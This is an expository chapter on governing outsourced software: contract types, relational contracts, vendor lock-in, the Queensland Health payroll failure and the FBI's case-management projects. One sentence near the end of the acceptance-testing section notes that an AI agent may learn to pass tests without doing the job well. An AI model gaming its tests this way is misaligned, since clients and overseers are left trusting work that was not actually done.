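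At this vendor, familiar clients were more likely to have fixed-price contracts, contrary to Banerjee and Duflo's prediction. The vendor had done an average of 10.5 earlier projects for clients on fixed-price contracts and 4.4 for those paying by the hour. The whole industry also moved towards fixed prices as it aged, with fixed-price contracts rising from 38 percent of Indian IT revenue in fiscal 2009 to 48 percent about five years later, according to NASSCOM figures reported by Hindu Business Line (2015). The newspaper took this as a sign that vendors had matured and that overseas clients had grown comfortable with them.

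The two patterns are compatible if familiarity can make either type of contract more acceptable. A client that trusts its vendor is more willing to accept an hourly bill. But a vendor that has already done ten projects on a client's systems can estimate the eleventh fairly well, so a fixed price is less risky for it. The choice may then depend on which party has more bargaining power. Gopal and Koka cite a 2003 study by Gopal and others, which found that bargaining power, competition and the parties' earlier dealings influenced the choice of contract.

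Gopal and Koka found that fixed-price projects earned the vendor less profit than hourly ones after adjusting for size, duration, team size and several other differences. The gap was equal to about half the average profit on an hourly project. Before these adjustments, the average fixed-price project earned about 2.4 times as much profit as the average hourly one. But fixed-price projects took about 50 percent more effort, and larger projects earned more under either type of contract.

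The reversal shows that a simple comparison of contract types can mislead. Fink and Lichtenstein point out that software engineers regard project size as crucial to planning and success, yet neither economic nor organizational theory treats size itself as a factor in the choice of contract. The adjusted result agrees with earlier research. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, an analysis of 93 projects by a leading Indian vendor, starts from the finding that offshore vendors on average make more profit on time and materials. Vendors may charge clients too little for taking on the risk of overruns in fixed-price contracts, though competition for those contracts could also explain the difference.

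Fixed-price projects were of higher quality than hourly ones, averaging 3.95 versus 3.64 on a five-point scale, and the gap was still about a quarter of a point after adjustment. This is surprising, because a vendor on a fixed price saves money by doing less. One explanation is that vendors put their best people on the projects where their own money is at risk, as Arora and Asundi had observed in Indian firms. An hourly client can ask for certain skills but has trouble checking that it got them.

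The quality scores came from the vendor's own business unit managers, who were also responsible for the projects' finances. If a team had cut corners that the client would not notice, its manager might not have known either, or might have kept quiet. Gopal and Koka had defect records for 46 projects, and among these, projects with higher scores had fewer defects in acceptance testing and fewer requests for modification, so the scores at least partly reflect quality. But acceptance tests and modification requests only reveal defects that someone noticed, so they can't show whether fixed-price vendors cut corners where nobody looked.

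### Flexibility helped the side that carried the risk

Gopal and Koka mainly asked whether a good relationship improves a project, and for whom. They measured relational governance by the two sides' behavior rather than their trust in each other. The business unit managers rated how flexible the parties had been in five areas: payment, warranty and liability, installation and testing, disputes, and project management. The average rating was about 2.8 out of 5 under both types of contract.

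More flexibility went with higher vendor profit only on fixed-price projects, and with higher quality only on hourly ones. The increase in quality associated with an extra point of flexibility was about a quarter of a point larger on an hourly project than on a fixed-price one. The associated increase in profit was larger on a fixed-price project, by more than the average profit on an hourly project.

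Gopal and Koka's explanation is that flexibility helps the party that the written contract leaves exposed. Suppose the retail chain has agreed a fixed price for its payroll system, and halfway through the job a new union agreement changes the overtime rules. Under the written contract, the vendor might have to absorb the cost. A flexible client would extend the deadline, drop a less important feature or pay for part of the change. Any of these would protect the vendor's profit but would not necessarily improve the software.

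If the chain is paying by the hour, it will pay for the overtime change in any case. It risks the vendor assigning inexperienced programmers or letting the work drag on. Under such a contract, a flexible vendor might assign a more senior programmer than the contract requires, or fix faults after the warranty expires. This gives the chain better software and hardly changes the vendor's profit on the project.

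The other side may have its own reasons to go along with this. A client with a fixed price may fear that a vendor losing money will skimp on quality. A vendor paid by the hour may fear that the client will end the project, or may hope to win the next one. Gopal and Koka call these reasons speculative, but both fit the logic of repeat dealing. The hourly vendor's reward would come from later projects, so it would not appear in the profit figures for this one.

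Flexibility was greater when the requirements were unstable or programmers kept leaving the team, which suggests that the parties relied on it when the contract alone was not enough. It also rose slowly with the number of earlier projects for the same client. Each extra point on a five-point scale for the experience of the client's IT department was associated with as much additional flexibility as 25 to 32 earlier projects. Experienced clients also got better software, and the vendor made more profit on their projects. A client that wants a better relationship may therefore gain more from improving its own IT department than from staying with the same vendor for years.

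All of these are associations, and in some the causation may be reversed, since both sides may find it easier to be generous when a project is going well. A manager who remembers a project fondly might also rate it highly for both flexibility and quality. But that bias would presumably affect fixed-price and hourly projects alike, so it does not easily explain why the link with quality appeared in only one of them. The bias does not affect the profit figures, which came from the vendor's accounts.

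The evidence is fairly weak. The difference in the effect on profit was about twice its standard error, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample also left out 15 projects because their managers were travelling or had left the company. If any managers left because of their projects, those projects may have been among the worst.

Because the study covers a single vendor, differences between vendors can't distort the comparison. But this was a leading firm with much to lose from a bad reputation, so the results don't establish how flexibility affects clients of a struggling or dishonest vendor, which could easily exploit a relaxed attitude to deadlines and warranties. The benefits may also have come from habits peculiar to this company. Testing that would require projects from many vendors, ideally with quality scores from people who worked for neither side.

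### Writing the relationship into the contract

Most of this flexibility is informal, and it may disappear when the managers who practised it change jobs. Some lawyers and researchers therefore want to write the relationship itself into the contract. The idea draws on the work of two American legal scholars, Ian Macneil and Stewart Macaulay, who saw the written terms of many contracts as an outline that the parties fill in with unwritten understandings.

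In a 2019 Harvard Business Review article, *A New Approach to Contracts*, David Frydlinger, Oliver Hart and Kate Vitasek set out a method for creating formal relational contracts. Hart is a Nobel laureate known for his work on incomplete contracts. Vitasek had earlier led the University of Tennessee research behind "Vested" outsourcing, a model that combines shared goals with payment for results. A formal relational contract is still legally enforceable and includes a price and a description of the work. It adds agreed goals, principles for treating each other fairly, joint bodies to run the relationship, and a procedure for changing the terms.

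For the retail chain, the shared goal might be that every employee gets the right pay on the right day, even after the law changes. One principle might be that neither side will profit from a surprise that the other could not have prevented. A committee of two managers from each side would meet every month and see the same figures on errors and costs. When the overtime rules change, the contract would require the committee to estimate the extra work and divide the cost according to the principles. An ordinary contract might only require changes to be in writing, and leave the two sides to argue about whether the new overtime rules count as a change.

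The procedure does not remove the conflict of interest. The vendor still knows more than the chain about how long the change will take, and can exaggerate the time needed. Joint committees help only if someone on the client's side can judge an estimate. The principles are also vague enough for two honest people to disagree about them. Their main value may be that they give a party who feels badly treated a way to raise the matter early, making that party less likely to retaliate by quietly doing the minimum.

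One of the article's examples is the strained relationship between Island Health, the public health authority for Vancouver Island in Canada, and South Island Hospitalists, a group of doctors who look after patients in its hospitals. Administrators and doctors worked together on a relational contract, and afterwards both sides described the relationship as much better. However, this success was reported by the parties themselves and advocates of the method, and there was no similar group of doctors with an ordinary contract for comparison. The months of talks might have improved the relationship regardless of what the contract said. A hospital can also observe its doctors at work every day, which a client of an offshore vendor cannot do.

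Using data on the outsourcing of information services, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger found in 2002 that managers who wrote more detailed, customized contracts also tended to rely more on relational governance, and that the combination went with better performance. Some theorists would expect the opposite, because they think that spelling everything out signals distrust and that partners who trust each other need only a short contract. Gopal and Koka report that the evidence since 2002 has mostly agreed with Poppo and Zenger. They think this is because a software project almost always starts with a written contract, and much of the cooperation consists of interpreting and adjusting it. They allow that trust may replace the contract in some alliances, where the partners know each other well and the benefits are too uncertain to write down.

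### Lock-in and lax checking

Repeat dealing keeps a vendor honest only if the client notices bad work and would really leave, and a long relationship can weaken both conditions. After ten years with one payroll vendor, the retail chain may have stopped reading the test reports because nothing has gone wrong for a while. It may also depend on the vendor's programmers because no one else understands the system.

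An unhappy client may still have good reason to stay with its vendor. Any replacement would have to train new programmers on the client's systems, which takes time and money. Olken remarks that a client with an established vendor may refuse a new one even at a price of zero. The new vendor could be one of the dishonest ones, and the client would learn this only by receiving bad work. If switching would cost the retail chain $300,000, a vendor that knows this can supply an update that is $50,000 worse than it should be without much fear of losing the contract.

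Gopal and Koka found that the more projects the vendor had already done for a client, the higher its managers rated the quality of the next one, and the lower its profit on that project. A vendor that exploited its position in this way would be expected to do the opposite, earning more from old clients and giving them worse work. With ten more earlier projects, the quality rating was about 0.08 points higher on the five-point scale, and profit was lower by roughly a third of the average profit on an hourly project. The lower profit suggests that regular clients used their position to bargain for better terms, but this result was only marginally significant and disappeared in one of the alternative analyses.

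This evidence is more informative about lock-in than about lax checking. If clients checked less as they came to trust the vendor, they would find fewer defects and request fewer modifications, and the vendor's managers might well conclude that quality had improved. Bad relationships would also have ended early, so the clients with many earlier projects were mostly those with reason to be satisfied. To tell whether these clients were getting better software or only checking it less closely, someone would have to inspect projects for old and new clients equally thoroughly.

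A client can protect itself at a modest cost. The retail chain could have an outsider read a random sample of the code each year, even when everything seems fine. A small sample is enough, because in a secure relationship the vendor stays honest if the client notices even one bad update in six. The chain could also insist on owning the code and on documentation that another firm could use. Giving a small project to a second vendor now and then would cost more than giving everything to the first, but the chain would have an alternative vendor.

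## Milestone acceptance and the Queensland Health payroll system

Under milestone acceptance, a client tests each deliverable before paying for it, rather than relying on repeat business, which may leave bad work unnoticed. One of the best-documented cases is the payroll system that IBM built for Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in the Australian state of Queensland. The system went live in March 2010 and failed to pay many staff. The main account is *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report*, by a retired judge, Chesterman (2013). The state's premier, Newman (2013), told parliament in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report* that the inquiry had held 36 days of public hearings and examined 60 witnesses.

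### From specification to warranty

Acceptance starts with a specification. The retail chain might write that anyone who works more than eight hours in a day earns time and a half for the extra hours. The chain and its vendor then turn each requirement into test cases with a known answer. For instance, a cashier on $20 an hour who works ten hours in a day should get $220. A *requirements traceability matrix* lists every requirement next to the tests that cover it, so anyone can spot a requirement with no test.

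The vendor first carries out *system testing*, checking that each part works and that the parts work together. The client's staff then carry out *user acceptance testing*, running realistic cases from start to finish. Few defects should be left by then, because this stage is meant to give users confidence in the system.

When a test fails, the two sides record a defect and grade its severity. Queensland's test plan had four grades.

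| Severity | Meaning | Example at the retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, showstopper | A function does not work and there is no way around it | Nobody can start the pay run |
| 2, major | A major function does not work, or pay results are wrong | Night staff do not get their allowance |
| 3, minor | A small part does not work, but a workaround exists | Clerks must type in one tax code by hand |
| 4, cosmetic | Spelling, format or alignment is wrong | A column in a report is out of line |

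The exit criteria set out which defects may remain when testing ends. The parties agree on them in advance so that nobody has to decide under pressure. If the system meets them, someone with authority signs to accept it on the client's behalf. The signature releases a payment and usually starts a warranty period, during which the vendor repairs defects at its own expense.

Each step depends on the earlier ones. If nobody wrote down an overtime rule, no test case will cover it, and the vendor can argue that the warranty doesn't either.

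### A specification that left out much of the job

Queensland Health paid about 78,000 people every second Wednesday, at a cost of about $210 million each time (amounts in this case are in Australian dollars). According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), their pay depended on several agreements and 13 awards, which set pay and conditions for groups of employees. Together these produced over 200 allowances and about 24,000 combinations of employee groups and calculation rules. The old payroll system, LATTICE, dated from 1997, and its supplier stopped supporting it in 2008. In LATTICE's last eight pay cycles, about 20 percent of pays needed correcting.

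IBM's contract was with CorpTech, a government technology agency, not Queensland Health. In January 2008, CorpTech approved a fixed price of $6.19 million for IBM to replace the LATTICE payroll system that year. The parties had allowed about a month to work out what the new system had to do. IBM assumed that it could reuse the Department of Housing's new payroll system with very little customization, though that department had only 1,200 to 1,300 employees and one award structure.

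CorpTech accepted IBM's scope document so that work could begin, and left the open points for later negotiation. Queensland Health did not formally approve the scope until 20 months into the project. Meanwhile, IBM believed it owed the State what was in the documents. Some officials thought IBM had promised a payroll system and so had to deliver one that paid people correctly, even if nobody had told it all the rules. Chesterman concluded that the system as originally specified could not have worked as a payroll. IBM knew this and had warned that changes were likely. He called the officials' view "unjustified and grossly negligent", but also criticized IBM for leaving the scope vague and charging for the changes.

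The fixed price gave the State little protection. CorpTech approved more than 47 change requests, and IBM's price rose to about $24 million. The largest request added $9 million, and IBM delivered the document justifying it 17 days after the State approved the money. A Queensland Health manager complained in July 2009 that the fixed-price contract had turned into a time-and-materials one.

The vague scope also made test results hard to interpret. When the system got someone's pay wrong, Queensland Health could call the error a defect, while IBM could call the fix a new requirement and charge for it. A traceability matrix might have settled such arguments, but Queensland Health never agreed to IBM's version because it left out many of the department's needs.

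Queensland Health therefore told Brett Cowan, who managed the final round of acceptance testing for the firm K. J. Ross, to ignore IBM's matrix. With help from people who knew the pay rules, his team ran real pay scenarios and checked the results. IBM objected that many of the failures were not defects under the contract. But Chesterman thought Cowan's approach was correct, since tests based only on IBM's matrix would have missed very many defects that affected pay. Testing software against the actual job can reveal what a specification left out, but it does not settle who should pay for the repair.

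### Tests that covered part of the system

User acceptance testing was supposed to take 11 weeks but took more than a year. The testers logged 1,003 defects in the third of four rounds, 691 of them major. In the fourth round they logged 1,007, including 805 major defects and 14 showstoppers, which brought the total for all four rounds to 2,422.

IBM argued that such counts were misleading because some defects were duplicates and others came from faulty test data. Cowan agreed, but said only about 20 percent of the defects were false. IBM's own testing manager gave a similar figure of 24 percent for the major ones. That still leaves over 1,900 real defects.

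The tests covered an estimated 60 percent of the system's functions, which the testing consultants considered good practice. If the untested 40 percent had defects at the same rate, it contained roughly 1,300 that nobody had found. These defects may have been fewer or less harmful than that estimate suggests, because testers usually start with the functions people use most.

IBM's own testing also had gaps. It ran a full system test in early 2009, then changed a lot of code to fix defects and meet new requirements. After each change, it retested only the parts it expected the change to affect. Cowan asked for another full test, but IBM replied that the State had already signed off on system testing. Chesterman thought IBM had probably not tested the system properly, or at least not the version that went live.

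Nobody tested whether payroll clerks could get through a normal fortnight's work on the new system. Even if the system calculated pay correctly, clerks still had to enter rosters from about 300 workplaces, which used different forms, in time for the pay run.

### Parallel pay runs

In a parallel pay run, the old and new systems both calculate the same fortnight's pay from the same rosters, but only the old one pays anyone. Reviewers then compare the two results for each employee. Any difference must come from a mistake in the old system, a mistake in the new one or a deliberate change to the rules. A major advantage is that testers don't have to think of every combination of shift and allowance beforehand, because the combinations come from the actual workforce.

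Queensland Health did only part of this. In July 2009 it compared individual pays for 10 percent of its employees. After the first stage of parallel testing, the systems still differed by $1.2 million. Later tests compared only average fortnightly totals. The last one, in February 2010, found a difference of $30,000, but it left out casual staff and overtime.

Totals can also match when individual pays are wrong. If a system overpays 1,000 nurses by $100 each and underpays 1,000 cleaners by the same amount, the totals still match. Queensland Health never repeated the comparison of individual pays in the eight months before the system went live, even though the software changed many times.

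SAP, which made the system's human resources software, had recommended a full parallel run, but the project board decided this would be too large and complex. Its concern was reasonable, because clerks would have had to enter every roster twice, and if just 5 percent of pays had differed, reviewers would have had 3,900 differences to explain. LATTICE's results were also a poor basis for comparison until staff had corrected them.

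But the board could have retested a sample, as the Queensland Audit Office concluded it should have. Even a modest sample reveals common errors, though it is less reliable for rare ones. If a rule applies to only ten people, a random sample of 7,800, a tenth of the workforce, will include none of them about 35 percent of the time. But an error in that rule would affect only those ten people, and errors that could cause a crisis would show up many times in the same sample.

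### A pass mark that moved

Under the original plan, the system could not enter or leave user acceptance testing while it had unresolved showstoppers or major defects. A separate test, agreed in November 2008, set time limits for the two main stages of the pay run. The State relaxed these requirements one after another.

| Date | Requirement | What the State accepted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | The two stages of the pay run finish within 8 and 6 hours | The second stage took more than 10 hours |
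| May 2009 | No major defects at the start of acceptance testing | The third round began with numerous major defects |
| July 2009 | Major defects include any major function that does not work | The board narrowed the definition, and some major defects became minor |
| September 2009 | No major defects at the start of acceptance testing | The fourth round began with 11 major defects |
| December 2009 | No major defects at the end of acceptance testing | Major defects could remain if there was a plan to manage them |

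The State lost most of its bargaining power with its first concession. IBM had agreed that failing the speed test would put it in default, but a committee of officials let the company continue because it had a plan to improve. Chesterman called this "a grave error", because the State could have used the default to renegotiate the whole project. The State's lawyer had advised sending IBM a notice of breach, and officials had drafts ready, but their superiors preferred to keep negotiating.

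Changing a defect's grade can be reasonable, since clerks may have an easy workaround for a fault that first looked serious. David Manfield, who gave expert evidence to the inquiry, considered a change acceptable if the project board had examined it and someone had documented it, but he objected to changing grades and criteria wholesale. Most of the relevant witnesses admitted that they had acted pragmatically or to meet the schedule.

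One regraded defect slowed down Workbrain, the rostering software, when clerks published rosters. Testers had graded it as major, but the plan for managing the remaining defects listed it as minor. By then the board required repairs before launch only for defects that affected pay. Slow publishing did not make pay calculations wrong, but the new system needed a roster before it could pay an employee. The defect remained at launch, and auditors found that it had contributed to Workbrain's slowness.

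The board agreed to end acceptance testing on 22 January 2010. Cowan's final report is dated five days later, almost seven weeks before launch. He said the State could either delay until IBM had run another full system test, or accept that untested functions might fail and repair them while the system was paying people. He predicted many problems but could not estimate their number or effect. Manfield said he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

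### Why the board went live

The project board made the final decision to proceed by telephone at 7 a.m. on 14 March 2010. Its chair, Adrian Shea of Queensland Health, recalled that he and his colleagues had asked everyone whether they were happy to go ahead, and nobody objected. CorpTech officials and an IBM executive also took part, so the vendor had a say in whether its own system was ready.

The board went ahead mainly because it feared that LATTICE would break down and leave all 78,000 employees unpaid. Waiting could also have cost the State $1 million a month, and a risk assessment described the workforce as worn out by the project. The same assessment warned that errors could carry over from one pay run to the next until the situation became unsustainable, but still recommended going ahead.

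The danger from LATTICE was real, but the board seems to have treated it as more immediate than it was. The head of the team that supported LATTICE said his agency would have kept it running because it would have had no other choice. Janette Jones, who worked on the project for Queensland Health, thought it could probably have lasted another six months. But she believed that fixing the new system would take two years, so a short delay might not have helped much. The board also had no estimate of how many people the new system might fail to pay, so it could not properly compare the two risks.

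An acceptance test gives a client little power if the client is in no position to reject the work. Keeping LATTICE properly supported would have cost money, but it would have allowed the board to reject the new system.

### The first pay days and the cost

Payroll clerks had one week instead of the usual two to enter data for the first pay run. The software was slow and unfamiliar, and a backlog was already building up. Some temporary employees received nothing because their contract dates had not transferred correctly from LATTICE. Managers had no *exception reports*, which would have listed unusual pays before the money went out, so employees discovered many of the mistakes themselves. According to a Queensland Government statement (2013), many employees went without pay for weeks. CIO reports that the Auditor-General found others had been overpaid and that Queensland Health had made emergency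 cash payments.

Acceptance testing produced 2,422 defect reports across all its rounds, including false defects and ones that IBM had fixed. The same government statement wrongly gives that total as the number of known defects when the system went live. Cowan counted 26 known showstoppers and major defects at the end of testing, after the regrading. A list that short may have looked manageable to the board, but it could not include defects in functions that nobody had tested.

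In iTnews' *IBM under fire for QLD Health bungle*, IBM said that it stood by the quality of its system and was not responsible for many key parts of the project. It had some grounds for this, because Queensland Health had reorganized its payroll offices and introduced a new fax system for rosters at the same time, which made problems harder to fix. Chesterman accepted that such factors had contributed but found that the software was also a material cause.

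By the end of March 2010, the project had cost $64.5 million, of which IBM had received about $21 million. The Queensland Government's *Health Payroll Commission of Inquiry announced* put the eventual cost at $1.25 billion or more. Ross (2013), the head of the testing firm, quotes the inquiry's own estimate of about $1.2 billion over eight years in *Evidence of Testing*. Some of this is presumably the normal cost of running such a large payroll rather than a loss from the failure.

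The State had little left to withhold, since only $3.3 million of IBM's price, about 14 percent, still depended on final acceptance. It began to pursue its contractual remedies but then settled with IBM through a supplemental agreement, partly because it feared having an unsupported system. Chesterman found that officials had not investigated the matter well enough, and that ending IBM's services would not have risked a catastrophic collapse.

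### When acceptance tests work

Payroll is well suited to acceptance testing. Once the rules are clear, a given roster has one correct pay amount, which a tester can work out in advance. The old system also provides thousands of real cases for comparison. Even in Queensland, the tests found serious defects more than a year before launch, and Cowan's warning turned out to be right. Chesterman believed that many of the later problems would not have happened if the board had listened to it.

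Better preparation might also have helped. Malcolm Thatcher, chief information officer of Mater Misericordiae Health Services, told the inquiry about a successful human resources system that took three years to scope. Queensland Health's scoping took one month. Thatcher's example is a single case, and he oversaw the project himself.

The retail chain could sensibly compare individual pays over several ordinary pay cycles, including one with a public holiday. Clerks should enter the rosters themselves at normal speed, since using vendor-prepared data would not reveal a slow roster screen. The head of the pay office should sign off on the system, because the project manager has a deadline to meet and the head will have to face unpaid employees. Any change to the pass mark should need the same signature.

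This approach has limits. A client buying something it has never had before has no old system to run alongside the new one. Nor can a client test a consultant's recommendation against a known answer. Even where known answers exist, a vendor or an AI agent may learn to pass the tests without doing the job well.

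## Client-side engineers and the FBI's case-management systems

In an acceptance test, a client examines a system from the outside, usually after the vendor has built most of it. A client that employs its own software engineers can inspect the system's internal workings much earlier. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a useful case because it bought nearly the same system under three different arrangements. It wanted software in which its agents could record leads, file evidence and get documents approved. With the old system, Automated Case Support, an agent had to go through 12 screens to upload one document.

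| Attempt | Who ran development | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Case File, 2001–2005 | Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) | $170 million | The FBI abandoned it |
| Sentinel, 2006–2010 | Lockheed Martin | $425 million planned for the whole project, later $451 million | Unfinished when the FBI took over |
| Sentinel, 2010–2012 | The FBI | $441 million for the whole project since 2006, leaving out $60 million of running costs | In use since July 2012, without many planned features |

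### What a review team does

Suppose the retail chain hires two engineers as an in-house review team for its payroll project. They work out with the pay office what the system must do, and they decide how its main parts will fit together. For example, they decide to put all the tax rules in one place.

Every Friday the client's engineers read some of the vendor's new code. In the third week they find the same tax rate typed into six different files and ask the vendor to move it into one. The change takes a day. Without these engineers, the chain would have discovered the problem years later, when the rate had spread to sixty files.

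The engineers also build the system themselves, turning the vendor's source code into a running program on the chain's own computers, and then run the tests. If the build fails, the vendor may have left out something that another firm would need to take over the code. Every two weeks a payroll clerk tries out whatever works so far, such as the overtime screen. This lets the chain check the vendor's progress reports, since a vendor can report that a project is 60 percent complete when nothing runs yet.

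Finally, the engineers can refuse a delivery. A refusal has to stop payment or the next stage of work, because managers with a deadline can easily ignore a team that only gives advice.

### A client without software engineers

SAIC won its contract in June 2001, originally to give the old system a modern web interface. After the attacks of September 11, the FBI decided to replace the old system and wanted the new one in 22 months. FBI staff and contractors met several times in early 2002 to work on the requirements, but the FBI did not settle them until that November. SAIC's staff on the project grew to the equivalent of 250 full-time people, with eight teams writing different parts at once.

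The contract reimbursed SAIC's costs and allowed it to earn an additional fee for good performance. *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2005) reports that FBI managers blamed this arrangement, complaining that the contract set no firm milestones, required no progress reviews before work continued, and carried no penalties for missed deadlines. But contractors advising the FBI told the auditors that weak government management had done more harm than the contract's terms.

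The advisers had a good case. Zalmai Azmi, who became the FBI's chief information officer in 2004, testified that the FBI could have moved to a performance-based contract once it had settled the requirements, but it kept the old contract. A contract that reimburses costs also depends on the client watching the work, and the FBI had few people who could do that. In a hearing published by the Senate Committee on Appropriations as *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), FBI director Robert Mueller explained that he had brought in people from companies such as IBM and Lucent. He had not provided a software engineer capable of "drilling down" into what SAIC was writing.

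The FBI paid an outside firm, Mitretek Systems, to help with engineering, testing and contract management, but the FBI's own managers kept changing. From November 2001, 15 key IT managers worked on the project, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. The FBI's scheduler reported that the bureau could not check whether SAIC's timetable was realistic because it did not know the scheduling software SAIC used. The FBI later disputed this.

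SAIC suffered from the turnover too. It told the senators that each new manager interpreted the requirements differently, and that FBI agents often rejected finished work and asked for something else. A permanent technical team could have given SAIC consistent answers. It might also have noticed that SAIC, as the company later admitted, was not making its eight teams follow the same coding standards.

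### A good demonstration and a bad delivery

Mueller saw a demonstration of the Virtual Case File in November 2003 and was impressed. SAIC delivered the software the next month, and FBI staff immediately found 17 deficiencies, which became 59 on closer inspection. The FBI eventually counted about 400 problems and refused to accept the system.

The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, to review its modernization program. Like Mueller, the council's committee was impressed by a demonstration. It saw what it called a "canned demonstration" of a mock-up and concluded that the software should help agents considerably. In *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004), the committee nevertheless warned the FBI not to switch every office to the new system at once. It also criticized the FBI for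 building no prototypes that real users could try and for leaving little time for testing. The committee found that some work orders gave prices to eight or nine significant figures, while the schedules specified almost nothing about what SAIC would deliver or when the FBI would check it.

In January 2004, the FBI's acting chief technology officer brought in a group of contract engineers, who examined the design and found 37 basic flaws. One was that the backup for a server sat directly below it, so a can of soda spilled on the server could disable both. A demonstration would not have revealed this. The group thought the FBI should have had engineering expertise from the start, so that it could be an educated consumer and direct more of the technical work.

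The FBI had little to gain by the time it refused delivery, because it was paying SAIC for its work whether or not the system was acceptable. SAIC had received $115.2 million by February 2005. It offered to fix the problems in another year for $56 million more, but the FBI declined. Mueller put the loss at $104.5 million, after subtracting unspent money and whatever the FBI could reuse. Because the old system still ran, the FBI could reject the new one without stopping its work. Queensland Health's managers did not think they had that choice.

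The FBI had also failed to act on earlier warnings. Within months of the project's start, its own inspectors and consultants had reported undocumented requirements and the lack of a single project manager. In May 2004, Mueller told senators that he expected the Virtual Case File by the end of the year. Senator Patrick Leahy later pointed out that, the day before that testimony, the FBI had asked what it would cost to shut down 90 percent of the work. Mueller said he was not familiar with the request. SAIC's chief executive had assured him that the company could deliver, and Mueller added that people like to bring a director good news. Engineers inside the FBI would have helped only if Mueller had heard their bad news.

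### Hired reviewers

A client without its own engineers can hire some for *independent verification and validation*. Verification means checking that software meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it meets users' actual needs. The engineers are independent if they do not work for the developer. At the retail chain, they might verify that the system pays time and a half after eight hours, then validate that clerks can enter all the overtime before the pay run.

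In the second half of 2004, the FBI had the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation examine the software that SAIC had delivered the previous December. Its engineers took a sample of requirements and tried to trace each one through the design to the code. They also read hundreds of code modules, mainly large, complicated ones and those that handled security and workflow. They found no assurance that the software met its requirements and recommended that the FBI discard it.

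They found that one design decision in the Virtual Case File caused two problems. The system used controls built into the database to check whether a user was allowed to see a record. Outside programs could not use these controls, so the FBI could not simply add commercial search or analysis tools. The checks also made ordinary database searches unacceptably slow. A reviewer could have raised both problems before anyone wrote the code, but Aerospace found that SAIC had never held the preliminary and critical design reviews, the two system-level reviews at which engineers normally do this.

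SAIC objected that Aerospace had judged an unfinished product, but according to Azmi, the contract called for a working version that December. SAIC also complained that Aerospace had ignored the folders in which SAIC's developers documented their code, though the reviewers said they had looked at examples during a one-day visit. Apart from some database performance figures, the reviewers saw no test results, and they acknowledged that judging a system mainly from documents can make it look worse than it is. Their review is therefore better evidence that another firm would have struggled to maintain the software than that the software did not work.

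The report arrived in January 2005, more than a year after the delivery. A client can instead hire reviewers from the first day, but it still needs someone who can understand and act on their findings. Independent reviewers may also catch faults that an in-house team would miss in requirements it wrote itself. Aerospace found that the document describing how FBI agents would use the Virtual Case File did not match the list of requirements. The people who wrote both might have missed the mismatch.

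### Sentinel under Lockheed Martin

The FBI ended the Virtual Case File in March 2005 and hired Lockheed Martin to build Sentinel a year later. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit IV* (2008), the contract was worth $305 million and had four phases. The FBI expected to spend another $120 million on a program office to manage the work.

The FBI was a much better prepared client this time. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited it with better investment planning, a more mature plan for how its systems should fit together, and an office dedicated to Sentinel. The FBI also intended to use commercially available components and planned independent verification and validation. Computerwoche quotes the auditors' view that these plans gave "reasonable assurance" of success if the FBI followed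 them, though the program office still had vacancies.

FCW's *FBI pushes back completion date for Sentinel file system* (2009) reports that the project's second phase still took three months longer than planned. The FBI spent $18 million from its reserves, partly because some of the work needed unexpected re-engineering. It said this was not a cost overrun because the reserves were part of the budget. The Inspector General replied that the delay and extra spending made later overruns more likely. Both positions were reasonable, since the reserves existed for such surprises but the money spent was no longer available for later phases.

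These problems became known earlier than those of the Virtual Case File because the Inspector General audited Sentinel regularly while Lockheed Martin was building it. The larger program office did not prevent them, but it is hard to tell whether that is evidence against in-house review, because the $120 million covered administration and contractor support as well as staff, and the total does not show how many of the people it paid for could read Lockheed Martin's code.

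### Sentinel under the FBI

In 2010 the FBI took direct control of development, using a smaller team that still included contractors. It switched to *agile* development, in which programmers build a few features at a time and show users working software every few weeks. FBI staff now decided what the team would build next, rather than waiting to judge each phase after Lockheed Martin had finished it. This gave them more control than a review team normally has.

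That October, The Washington Times (2010) reported the Inspector General's "significant concern" about the FBI's plan for completing Sentinel. Thomas Harrington, an FBI official, replied that the auditors had offered no alternative and that the FBI was already carrying out two of their three recommendations by reassessing what Sentinel needed to do and ranking the remaining requirements by importance.

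Sentinel went live in July 2012. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014) lists records, workflow and evidence management, searching, and information sharing among Sentinel's functions. Most FBI employees routinely used it in their work, and those the auditors surveyed said its overall effect was positive. The auditors still had a few concerns, but the FBI now had a system that its agents used, unlike the Virtual Case File.

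Sentinel cost about $501 million, or $50 million over budget, including operations and maintenance. The FBI put the total at $441 million, which was $10 million under budget. InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* reports the Inspector General's finding that the FBI's figure left out $60 million for operations and maintenance, which the original projections had included. Sentinel also lacked many of the features in the original plan.

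### How much credit the FBI's engineers deserve

The final phase built on four years of work by Lockheed Martin, so comparing its cost with that of either earlier attempt would be unfair. The team also had less to build, since the FBI had reconsidered what it needed. By then the bureau had the modern computers and fast network that it was still installing while SAIC worked on the Virtual Case File. Mueller had expected to upgrade every computer's operating system before agents could use that software. Commercial products had also become available since 2001, and the two earlier attempts had taught the FBI a lot about its own requirements.

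An episode near the end of the Virtual Case File project suggests that scope and settled requirements mattered a great deal. In the summer of 2004, the FBI and SAIC agreed on a smaller version, about 10 percent of the full system, that would let agents submit documents for approval electronically. The requirements and acceptance tests were fixed in advance, and SAIC delivered it on time and within budget that December. The FBI then tried it in New Orleans.

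This was the same vendor that had failed a year earlier, and the FBI still had no engineering team running development. Azmi credited the performance-based contract, while SAIC emphasized the fixed requirements. The FBI had also changed, because Azmi now ran its technology and was willing to bring Mueller bad news. But this was also a smaller job, which is easier under any contract, and this version could not manage cases, the project's main purpose.

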